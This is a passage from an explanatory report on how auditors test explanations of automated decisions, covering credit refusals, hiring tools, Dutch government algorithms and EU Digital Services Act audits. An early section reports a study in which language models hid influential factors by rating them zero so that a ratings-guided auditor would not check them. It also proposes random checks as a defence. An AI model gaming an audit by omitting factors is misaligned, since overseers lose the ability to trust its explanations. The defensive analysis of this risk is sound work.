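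### Checking factors that the explanation leaves out

An auditor with a limited number of queries will naturally use them to check the reasons in the letter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) that this can reward leaving reasons out. In their set-up, a language model answers a question and rates how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor three times, records how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between its rating and that frequency.

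Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time. The honest rating is 0.5, but three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so this rating still incurs an average penalty of 0.083. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates everything 0 is never checked and receives no penalty. If the auditor ignores the ratings when choosing what to check, a rating of 0 incurs an average penalty of 0.333 per check, which is higher than the penalty for the honest rating.

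The remedy is to reserve some checks for factors chosen regardless of the report. This *floor* doesn't increase the total number of checks. Zhang and colleagues used results from 4,000 real cases to simulate a model that always chose the most rewarding report. The model reported 63.1% of factors truthfully when checks followed the ratings and 100% when they didn't. A 10% floor raised the lower figure to about 98%.

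A floor of 10% won't always be enough. If every factor changed the answer half the time, honest ratings would incur a penalty of 0.083 on every check, while rating everything 0 would incur a penalty of 0.333, but only on the floor's checks. The floor would have to exceed a quarter of all checks before honest ratings had the lower total penalty. With ten trials per factor instead of three, chance matters less and a floor of just over 9% would be enough.

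The researchers also tested five commercial language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on four benchmarks, covering social bias, arithmetic, reading several documents, and yes-or-no questions with evidence. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always hid factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted much less. Current models therefore seem unlikely to work out this incentive on their own, although a developer who tunes a system to pass audits might work it out for them.

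Omissions can occur without any such incentive. One benchmark question described a man and a woman at an engineering interview and asked who was good at maths. Changing the genders changed one model's answer, even though the model had given gender a rating of 0. An auditor who tested only the highly rated factors would have missed the effect of gender.

The same applies to a lender that uses no language model. For each letter, an auditor who can query Larkfield's model could also test one randomly chosen input that the letter doesn't name. With a sample of 299 letters and a model with 30 inputs, that would test each input about ten times.

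### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect selective explanations afterwards. A lender could fix its model, explanation method, settings and ranking rule before it issues any letters. But it would be hard for the lender to prove to an outsider, without revealing the model, that it kept to those choices.

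*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to do this for LIME. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. With each decision, it then sends the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the recipient verify that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model but reveals nothing else about the weights. LIME depends on random samples, so the lender and the recipient both contribute to the random number that generates them. This prevents the lender from picking a convenient set.

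Creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking one took at most 0.12 seconds, and each proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for Larkfield's 40,000 annual refusals would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one server. Proofs for a variant of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite result took nearly five minutes each.

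The test models were very small, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the other models combined five or six decision trees, and none had more than 23 inputs. These timings therefore don't show how long a large commercial model would take. Converting the neural networks' numbers into a form the cryptographic software accepts also reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1%. Most applicants would also need a consumer group or an app to run the check for them.

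A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model but, like any recomputation, it doesn't show that LIME describes the model faithfully. Yadav and colleagues note that the model itself could still be corrupt, and that ruling this out would take a separate proof of how the developer trained it. The proof also doesn't cover the credit file or the wording of the letter, so an auditor would have to check those separately.

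## What have regulators and public auditors found?

Regulators and national audit offices can often see more of a system than other outsiders. Since 2022, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have examined lenders, suppliers of hiring tools, employers and government agencies. They found many faults in how these organisations explain decisions, but most concern the arrangements around an explanation, such as a missing test or a notice that told people too little. None of the published findings includes an estimate of how many explanations were wrong.

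### US auto lenders

The CFPB's examination teams include technologists who analyse data and test models alongside examiners, lawyers and economists. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports on a selection of their examinations of companies that use credit-scoring models, including auto lenders.

Some of the auto lenders' models used more than a thousand variables, many of which lenders have not traditionally used to score credit. When a lender used one of these models to refuse an applicant, it had to reduce all that information to a few principal reasons. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with Regulation B, including in how they selected the reasons. The lenders also had not validated that their selection process produced accurate results.

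When a model uses many variables, the way a lender groups them can change the reasons given in a letter. For example, 40 variables about card use might each add 0.2 percentage points to an applicant's risk, while a missed payment adds 3. Card use comes first, with 8 points, if the lender groups those variables, but it may not appear in the letter at all if the lender ranks each variable separately.

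The CFPB does not object to post-hoc explanation methods, but a lender that relies on one must be able to validate its accuracy. CFPB examiners told the lenders they examined to test and validate their methods for identifying principal reasons. The lenders then updated their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025.

Another finding concerned discrimination but also affects explanations. The lenders kept any variable that their analysis found contributed to accuracy, and they did not have to assess how much it contributed or document a business reason for using it. A notice could therefore accurately name a factor that nobody at the lender could justify to an applicant who asked about it.

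These findings show that lenders had not validated the reasons in their letters, though those reasons may still have been correct. It is also unclear how many lenders were at fault, because the CFPB protects their anonymity by writing "institutions" in the plural even when a finding may concern only one.

The CFPB's examiners did more technical work on bias. They used open-source software to build alternatives to credit card lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce racial disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. A team that can do this could probably also recompute the reasons for a few hundred refusals, but the CFPB reports no such test.

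It is unclear whether examinations of this kind have continued. The CFPB's search for less discriminatory models relied heavily on the effects test, which the agency has since removed from Regulation B. The duty to give accurate reasons is unchanged, so examiners could still order a lender to validate its notices.

### Hiring tools in the UK

The ICO audited developers and providers of AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with the companies' consent. Some tools searched databases for candidates, while others scored CVs, written answers, interviews or games. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that detect emotions in video interviews.

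Most of the privacy policies listed the data the company used, the main purpose for using it and people's legal rights. But several mentioned AI only in very broad terms, if at all, so a candidate could read one of these policies in full without learning how software would score the application. The ICO calls such processing "effectively invisible".

In a more awkward case, a provider and recruiters referred candidates to each other's policies, and neither policy gave candidates enough information. The provider's tool scored written answers to interview questions, and the contracts did not make clear who had to inform candidates. An auditor would have needed to read both policies to find the problem, because someone who read only one might have accepted its reference to the other as adequate.

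The provider also had duties of its own. It used applications to develop its central tool, and it guessed candidates' characteristics from their names to monitor bias. Its policy contained very little about either, which the ICO considered a likely breach of the law. Several other providers guessed people's gender or ethnicity, and candidates did not always know this or have a way to see the results. A provider could answer an access request with everything the candidate had submitted but omit what it had inferred.

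Another company had built a large database from public profiles without telling the people in it. It argued that informing them would take disproportionate effort, but it had everyone's name and email address and had not considered the available options.

The auditors also asked how providers had weighed accuracy against explainability, since more data can make a tool more accurate but harder to explain. Several providers had no record of considering such trade-offs. One company had recorded its design decisions but did not always follow them, so an explanation of the tool based on those records would have been partly wrong.

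Providers of game-based assessments did better. They had published text and graphics explaining how they predicted skills and how they had trained and tested their tools. They included a link to this material with the invitation, so candidates could learn how a tool worked before using it.

The ICO's 296 recommendations also covered security, data retention, bias and other matters, so the total does not measure how bad the explanations were. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full, but they had agreed to be audited, so this mainly shows that they were willing to cooperate.

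Nearly all of this evidence concerns general information about a tool. The transparency part of the audits tested compliance with duties to inform people about data processing, not whether a rejected candidate received the real reasons. The providers had designed their tools to support human recruiters, so they could argue that a person would make and explain the decision. The employers would have to say whether recruiters used the tools that way.

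### Employers who thought a human was deciding

The ICO put that question to employers between March 2025 and January 2026. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the findings, it contacted 37 employers, met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. They provided privacy notices and risk assessments, and some demonstrated their tools. UK law on automated decisions was about to change, so the ICO focused on requirements common to the old and new law.

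Most of the employers thought the rules on solely automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making such decisions.

An employer can make this mistake in good faith. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks every eligible applicant to complete a personality assessment. Suppose its recruiters then read only the 500 applications with the highest scores. Software alone has rejected the other 9,500, even though a human chose everyone the company hired. Reading those applications for just five minutes each would take almost 800 hours, and the company bought the tool largely to avoid that work. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

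These employers believed that a human was making the decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer whose privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated". A candidate could not tell from this whether software would reject the application or how it would make that decision.

Many employers also assumed that a general privacy notice satisfied their separate duty to inform candidates about the particular decision. The ICO found no substantial evidence that employers gave meaningful information about the logic of their tools or the likely consequences for candidates. Employers also did not report how accurate the tools were. Some might have had no figure to report. In the earlier audits, one provider had not formally tested its tool before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random".

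Two of the case studies show why an auditor has to test the whole route to a human review:

- One employer used games to decide whom to interview. Its privacy notice disclosed the automated decisions, explained candidates' rights and linked to a form for contesting the result. However, the employer never directed candidates to the notice, and it gave them no information about the decision afterwards.
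- Another employer used a chatbot for first interviews. Its follow-up emails contained information about the decision and told candidates that they could ask for human intervention, but it had no method for handling these requests.

An auditor who checked only the documents could pass both employers. To find the faults, the auditor would have to go through the process as a candidate and request a review.

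In the ICO's view, some automated rejections fall outside the rules. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a decision because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. Larkfield's cut-off of 20% is also a fixed rule, but it applies to a score that comes from evaluating the applicant. An applicant who is rejected for accidentally ticking the wrong box may therefore have no right to an explanation under these rules.

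Employers and trade bodies worried that candidates could use detailed information to game the system, and some doubted that the public would understand it. The ICO replies that the information need not be complex or help candidates cheat. It can cover how the employer uses the tool to make decisions, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist. It is reasonable to worry that candidates would game the scoring rules, but that does not justify hiding how to reach a human reviewer.

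Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Many candidates had not been told clearly that software might have rejected them, so the low number of challenges is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the regulator asked them for evidence that they had done so. It also opened a consultation on new guidance, which ran until 29 May 2026, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The ICO did not name the employers or study what happened to candidates, so its findings do not show whether anyone lost a job because of a missing explanation or review.

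### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In its 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of nine government algorithms met all its basic requirements. The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), assesses each algorithm on twelve main elements, including responsibilities, bias, data protection, system access and backups. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of them. No element covers whether the reasons given to a particular person were accurate, and the closest concerns the agency's privacy policy. The other six algorithms could therefore have failed even if their agencies were able to explain their decisions.

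The table separates the findings on explanation from the rest.

| Algorithm | Met the requirements? | Main weaknesses | Findings on explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Yes | None rated high | Applicants learn the logic of the decision; public information about the algorithm |
| Matching traffic fines to addresses | Yes | None rated high | No public information specific to the algorithm noted |
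| Checks on welfare payments | Yes | None rated high | Public information about purposes, sources and retention |
| Housing benefit | No | IT security | Applicants learn the logic of the decision; information in the application process |
| State pension | No | IT security | Applicants learn the logic of the decision; public information about the algorithm |
| COVID-19 business support | No | IT security | Applicants learn the logic of the decision; information in the application process |
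| Passport photo quality | No | Outsourcing, bias checks, IT security, no data protection assessment | The agency does not know which variables the software uses |
| Crime forecasting | No | Bias checks, IT security, unnecessary data, no data protection assessment | No public information specific to the algorithm noted |
| Searching migrants' records | No | Outsourcing, IT security | No public information specific to the algorithm noted |

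Four of the algorithms made some decisions automatically. Applicants could learn the logic of these decisions, for example from a letter, and could object to them. Three of the four still failed the audit, mainly because the agencies could not show that only authorized staff had access to the system. But the algorithm for traffic fines passed, even though the auditors did not list its agency among those with specific information about their algorithms.

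The good result on letters has limits. Of the nine algorithms, the four that could decide by themselves were all technically simple, and three of those were decision trees, which people can read. The audit therefore provides no evidence about explaining an automated decision by a complex model. The auditors also do not report comparing the letters with the underlying decisions.

The auditors had little trouble understanding most of the models. The exception was the software that checks passport photos, which an outside supplier had developed and managed. The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the agency could not check whether the algorithm still worked as intended. If the software rejected someone's photo, the agency would struggle to give the real reason. The agency also could not rule out that the software rejected photos from some groups more often.

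The auditors also found that agencies did not always compare the cases going into an algorithm with the results coming out, and often assumed that it had worked if there were no error messages. A person whose case was lost along the way might receive neither a decision nor an explanation, and an auditor who checks a sample of letters could easily miss such a case.

The algorithm for COVID-19 support is an example of how an explanation can help an official. It automatically approved low-risk applications and sent the rest to an official, with advice on what to check, such as missing or contradictory data. The official then examined the whole application, and the algorithm never rejected anyone by itself. But the agency had not analysed how awards differed from applications, so it could not tell whether it had approved and rejected the right applications.

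After the audit, the state secretary for digitisation asked senior IT and privacy officers whether the agencies could safely keep using the six algorithms while fixing the problems. They assured her that the agencies could, and she accepted this. But several agencies disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It urged the responsible minister to make both organisations address the risks.

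### Later Dutch checks

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and counted 433 that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The total includes 167 experimental systems and 141 that were no longer in use. At least 120 systems were in use (NL Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems*, 2024), so even if every registered system was in use, the register covered fewer than one in five of them.

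About two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal work, such as turning speech into text, and did not directly affect the public, so their absence from the register matters less. But the count covered systems that learn from data, so it probably left out simple decision trees like the one for housing benefit. The software that decided a citizen's case might be in neither the register nor the count.

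The Netherlands Court of Audit found that for 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, sometimes because the organisation had never set goals. It also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, since high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions. This matters for explanations because the EU right to an explanation of an AI-based decision applies only if the system is high-risk.

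The office still audits three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit of government, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the Dutch lower house. It recently audited iTrechter, a police system that works with profiles. In the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors told parliament that every profile they examined had a clear purpose, but that for about half, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data or why less intrusive means would not do.

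The police also had not carried out a data protection assessment for the system, although a public prosecutor reviewed the justifications for the profiles. If the police later had to explain why a profile used certain data, they would have to reconstruct reasons that nobody had written down, and a reviewer would have trouble telling the original reasons from ones thought of later.

### The probation service's formulas

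In February 2026, inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry reported on the tools that the probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. The service uses these estimates in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges use the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. The inspectors found serious errors in one tool, OxRec, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Since 2018, the service had swapped the formulas for convicted people and suspects. The tool also did not properly account for drug use, ignored serious psychological problems, and relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden.

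In most of the affected cases, the tool underestimated the risk. The service stopped using the tool. Its director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the errors, but she considered this very unlikely.

The inspection mainly checked whether the scores were right, but the swapped formulas also show how an explanation can go wrong. Suppose a suspect had asked which factors determined his score. A probation officer who answered from a manual describing the intended formula would have given a false explanation, because the software was using the other one. An explanation computed from the software would have been faithful, but the score it explained would still have come from a formula meant for someone else.

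An auditor could have caught the swap by recomputing one suspect's score by hand from the intended formula and comparing it with the tool's result. To allow this, the service would have had to document both formulas clearly and record each person's inputs. A list of the factors behind each score might also have helped, because an officer who knew that a client had a serious psychological disorder might have noticed that the list never included it.

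The case also suggests that one warning may not lead to a full check. In 2020, researchers warned the ministry that OxRec's use of postcodes could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling. The service considered the warning and decided there was enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. The formulas remained swapped, but a review of whether postcode belonged in the tool might not have revealed that error.

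### How far the findings can be generalised

In both the UK and the Netherlands, organisations classify their own systems, and this influences which duties they face. UK employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, so they did not provide the safeguards for automated ones. Dutch agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Both findings give auditors further reason not to rely on an organisation's own list of automated or high-risk systems.

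Organisations in both countries had similar problems with suppliers. The recruiters who referred candidates to their supplier's policy had not properly settled who would explain what, and neither had the Dutch passport agency. As a result, they had no good explanation to give the people affected.

These patterns could plausibly occur elsewhere, but none of the figures can serve as a national failure rate. The table shows how the choice of subjects could affect the results.

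| Examination | How the subjects were chosen | Possible effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB, auto lenders | The agency published findings from selected examinations | The published cases may be worse than usual |
| ICO, hiring tools | Providers agreed to an audit | Companies with the most to hide could stay out |
| ICO, employers | Staff looked for signs of automation, and employers agreed to talk | More automation than average, but possibly more openness too |
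| Netherlands Court of Audit, nine algorithms | Auditors favoured high-impact, high-risk algorithms | More faults than average |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 433 systems | Organisations reported their own systems | Some systems may be missing or rated too favourably |

The way the ICO chose employers could have skewed its results in opposite directions. It found them partly through case studies on suppliers' websites, then narrowed the list by looking for evidence of automated decisions in the employers' privacy notices and careers pages. This makes automation look more common than it is among employers generally. But employers that never mentioned automation were less likely to be selected, so the worst privacy notices may be under-represented.

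The samples are also small. If the 37 employers had been a random sample, finding 16 that probably automated decisions would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 60%. Since the sample was not random, even that range does not apply to UK employers as a whole. The Algemene Rekenkamer likewise warns that the nine algorithms it audited do not support general conclusions about the Dutch government.

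Individual cases are still useful to an auditor, because they show faults that occur in practice and can be tested for elsewhere. If one employer using a chatbot has no way to handle review requests, an auditor has enough reason to send a test request to the next employer. But these examinations cover only three countries, and places with different laws, suppliers and regulators may have different problems.

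A regulator that already has access to lenders' models and records could produce better figures. It could recompute the reasons for a random sample of refusals at each lender it examines and publish the error rates without naming the lenders.

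## What has compulsory outside auditing shown on large online platforms?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each of the largest online platforms to pay for an outside audit every year, whereas the regulators discussed so far chose whom to examine, and some relied on volunteers. The platforms must also publish the audit reports, so anyone can compare how different auditors tested compliance with the same duties to explain.

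The audit duty applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine.

### What platforms have to explain

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send the user a *statement of reasons* when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content breaches it. It must also explain how to challenge the decision and whether automated tools found the content or helped make the decision. Under Article 17(4), the statement must be as precise and specific "as reasonably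 possible".

Suppose a collector posts a photo of an antique pistol to a history group and the platform removes it. If the platform tells him that software classified the photo as an offer to sell a firearm, he can reply that the pistol isn't for sale. He wouldn't know to make that argument if the platform told him only that he had broken the terms.

Article 27 requires a global explanation. Platforms must set out in plain language the main parameters of their *recommender systems*, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters, and any options for changing them.

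Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, electronically and free of charge. The platform must send a reasoned reply without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be fully automated. The reply is also an explanation, so an auditor has to test it the same way as the original notice.

### How the audit works

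Article 37 requires the audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The platform picks the auditor, which must have proven expertise. To protect its independence, the auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

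Before testing, the auditor rates three risks for each duty: that the platform breaches it, that the platform's own controls miss the breach, and that the audit misses it too. The auditor then seeks reasonable assurance on each duty and reaches one of three conclusions, which EUR-Lex summarises as positive, positive with comments, and negative. "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied.

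A single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion negative, so the overall opinion shows little about any particular duty. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of the 23 services compared received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative.

If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt an *audit implementation report*. In it, the platform must describe how it will carry out the recommendations or, if it won't follow one, justify that decision and set out any alternative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is a published example. Meta (2024) reported that more than 40 of its staff spent over 20,000 hours supporting the first audit of Facebook and Instagram.

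### Two auditors, one platform

X, formerly Twitter, changed auditors between the first two rounds. The consultancy FTI Consulting covered the year to 23 August 2024 in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The accounting firm BDO covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 in BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). The table compares their results with KPMG's figures for all the services in the 2025 round.

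| Duty | FTI on X, 2024 | BDO on X, 2025 | All services, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons (17.1 to 17.4) | Generally clear, but advertisers got too little detail | All positive | 5% to 18% negative, depending on the paragraph |
| Complaint handling (20.1 to 20.6) | Three positive, three positive with comments | All positive | Up to 24% negative, the highest being for replies to complaints (20.5) |
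| Recommender systems (27.1 to 27.3) | Two positive, one negative (27.2) | All positive | None negative |

For Article 17, BDO checked that X had a template for each kind of restriction and that software selected and filled in the templates automatically. BDO found the templates clear and specific, "following the benchmark as provided by X". The published test does not include that benchmark, so readers can't judge whether it was demanding.

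These are mainly design tests. If a moderator wrongly marks the collector's photo as a sale, the software will pick the template for prohibited goods and fill it in perfectly. To catch the error, an auditor would have to compare the notice with the photo, and BDO lists no such comparison.

BDO inspected at least one notice sent to a user and found that it contained the required elements. But the published report redacts the description of what BDO inspected, and its sampling appendix gives no sample sizes. Readers therefore can't tell whether BDO read a single notice or enough to estimate how many are wrong. BDO also applied no materiality threshold to these duties, so it is unclear how many bad notices would have led to a negative conclusion.

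FTI found that X told advertisers about removed ads only inside its ad management tool, without detailed reasons, and didn't tell users whose ad revenue it had paused about their options for redress. FTI recommended that X email advertisers detailed explanations. In its Article 17 tests, BDO mentions that X has a separate process for ads but doesn't say whether X fixed these faults.

For Article 20, BDO inspected the appeals function and looked at cases in which X had reversed a decision. It checked that X had recorded the grounds, restored the content on time and told the user. These checks are sensible, but reversed decisions would not show whether a platform wrongly rejects other complaints. The published steps don't include reassessing whether a rejected complaint should have succeeded. BDO also checked that qualified staff made the decisions, but this would not show whether they read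 the complaints carefully.

BDO rated both the inherent risk and the control risk for replies to complaints as low. These ratings look odd because auditors are supposed to consider previous audits when they rate risks, and FTI had attached comments to its conclusion on the same duty a year earlier. According to KPMG, 24% of conclusions on this duty across all platforms were negative in the 2025 round, up from 15%, mostly because of delays or missing information about redress.

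FTI and BDO differed most on Article 27. FTI gave X a negative conclusion on whether it explained its most significant recommendation criteria and their relative importance. BDO found both elements in X's public documentation and gave a positive conclusion. The two firms may have disagreed about how much detail was enough, since BDO's audit period began the day after FTI's ended and BDO recorded no notable changes to the audited systems. X may instead have improved the documentation late in FTI's audit or soon after.

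Neither conclusion shows that X's account of its recommender system is faithful. BDO's published tests for Article 27 were asking staff, reading the terms and documentation, and looking at the interface, including the "For You" and "Following" tabs. X could publish a plausible list of criteria that its software ignores and still pass these tests. To test faithfulness, BDO could have changed the value of one stated criterion for a set of posts, rerun the ranking and checked whether the posts moved.

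Some favourable conclusions rest on even less evidence. BDO found no cases to test for 14 duties, including those on out-of-court disputes over moderation, so it assessed only their design. It still concluded "positive with comments" for the out-of-court duties.

### What the public database shows

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that earlier transparency efforts mostly gave totals covering six months or more, with little about individual decisions. The database lets researchers look for vague or uniform reasons across the industry.

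Each entry has 35 fields, and the platform must choose one of 17 categories for the reason. The entry leaves out the moderated post, so the category is often the best clue to what happened. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's terms instead of a law.

That figure alone does not show a breach, because Article 17 accepts either ground and a platform's rules can prohibit things that the law allows. But a platform that relies on its terms must say which term the content breaks and why. Earlier studies that Ranucci and colleagues review found that platforms seldom used the optional fields for detail and often submitted formulaic text. In one study, nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

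Part of the problem is that the form's categories overlap. The subcategories of "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" include nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which more specific categories also cover. Because every breach of a specific rule also breaches the terms, a platform that removes a listing for a pistol could truthfully choose either "unsafe or prohibited products" or the catch-all, and it has no guidance on which to prefer.

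Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories. The catch-all category received 21.4% of the matches. But when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's matches agreed with the labels, so the 21.4% is much weaker evidence than the overlap in the form.

According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. Unless the two sources define "fully automated" differently, at least one is wrong. Since Article 17 requires platforms to tell users about automation, an auditor should check which version users received.

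An audit can pass a platform's submissions without detecting any of this. BDO gave X a positive conclusion after checking that it had an hourly job to update the database, that entries arrived without undue delay, and that they contained no personal data. A platform could meet all those tests while marking every decision "other violation". Auditors have found other faults in the database submissions. KPMG reports negative conclusions for 14% of services, down from 26%, with duplicate and missing statements among the problems.

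A database entry may be vague even when the user received a specific explanation, because the notice may contain details that the database has no field for. Outside researchers usually can't see the notice or the post. An auditor can see both, and could compare the post, the notice and the database entry for a few hundred randomly chosen decisions. This would show whether the vagueness comes from the platform's explanations or only from the reporting form.

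### When the Commission is already investigating

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion without finding that X had breached any duty. The Commission had opened proceedings on ten of the audited duties, and BDO did not test or reach a conclusion on them. Without those ten duties, its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion, so even the overall results are hard to compare across platforms.

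BDO explained that it didn't have enough information about the grounds for the Commission's proceedings to plan its tests. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) argues instead that auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. An industry group that includes BDO, Deloitte, EY and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. FTI, which had not followed this advice, gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and then hired BDO.

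Changing auditors is legal, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. But as a result, outsiders learned nothing new from the second audit about the duties the Commission most doubted X was meeting. One of these was to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. FTI had found that X did this. Across all services in the 2025 round, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, the highest share for any duty, but X's audit reached no conclusion on it.

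In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. According to KPMG, the faults included an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO had withheld its conclusions on the archive, so the fine neither confirmed nor contradicted its audit. The Commission can take audits into account, but it bases its decisions on its own findings. Albert leaves open whether FTI's work still informs the remaining investigation.

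The Commission has also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram breached their duties to let users report illegal content and appeal against decisions, the latter covered by Article 20, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. This is not a final decision, and it doesn't show that an auditor had wrongly passed the same feature.

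### Who sets the benchmark?

Critics object that platforms largely define the standards against which auditors judge them. Albert makes this argument about the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, for which auditors mostly checked whether a process and its paperwork existed. Platforms largely set the standards for explanations too. X's managers state in BDO's report that they are responsible for interpreting the requirements and "developing benchmarks, as needed". Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) lists management's own determinations of compliance before the auditor's report.

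An audit needs testable definitions of terms such as "specific" and "undue delay", but Ranucci and colleagues note that Article 17(4) has no benchmark or guidance for interpreting it. A platform's own definition can be useful if the auditor challenges and publishes it. In BDO's report, "undue delay" means taking more than seven days to confirm that X has received a report of illegal content, and "promptly" means telling the authorities about threats to life within 24 hours. Readers can argue that seven days is too generous for an automatic email, but they can't dispute X's definition of "clear and specific" because they don't know what it is.

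Defenders of the system can reply that standards take several rounds to settle, and some results fit this view. Between the first and second rounds, positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Negative conclusions on the basic duty to send a statement of reasons fell from 26% to 5%, or from about five services to one, and those on recommender systems fell to zero.

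But these figures can't show whether the explanations improved or the benchmarks became easier to meet. KPMG firms audit some of the platforms, so KPMG also has an interest in reporting progress. KPMG notes that many platforms still give too little detail about how they weight recommendation parameters. Article 27 expressly requires the reasons for each parameter's relative importance, so an auditor who responds to this gap with only a comment is applying a fairly lenient benchmark. Platforms also did worse on Article 17's requirement to be clear and specific than on the basic duty to send a statement. Only 46% of conclusions on clarity were positive without comments, and 15% were negative.

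Some results improved, but Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of any service in the second, even though it kept the same auditor. KPMG's counting method may explain part of the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article, so one negative conclusion could count several times.

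The protection of children is a better example of a standard that has begun to settle. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025, and most companies now compare their measures with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some judgements are still difficult, but readers can compare FTI's conclusion with the guidelines and not only with Pornhub's own standard.

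Statements of reasons have no equivalent guidelines. Further rounds of audits may make the platforms' interpretations more alike without making them more demanding. The European Commission discussed the database and transparency reports with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It has also asked for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA. It could use that evaluation to define what a specific reason must contain and to require auditors to publish how many notices they read and how many failed.

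## How do complaints and incident records keep the audit current?

An auditor reads 299 of Larkfield's letters from January to June, finds no errors and reports in August. By then the provider has released a new model version, and Larkfield has launched a mobile application form. The report is still accurate about the first half of the year, but it provides little evidence about letters sent in September. Larkfield sends about 110 refusals a day, so a fault that begins the day after an audit can affect thousands of people before the next annual audit.

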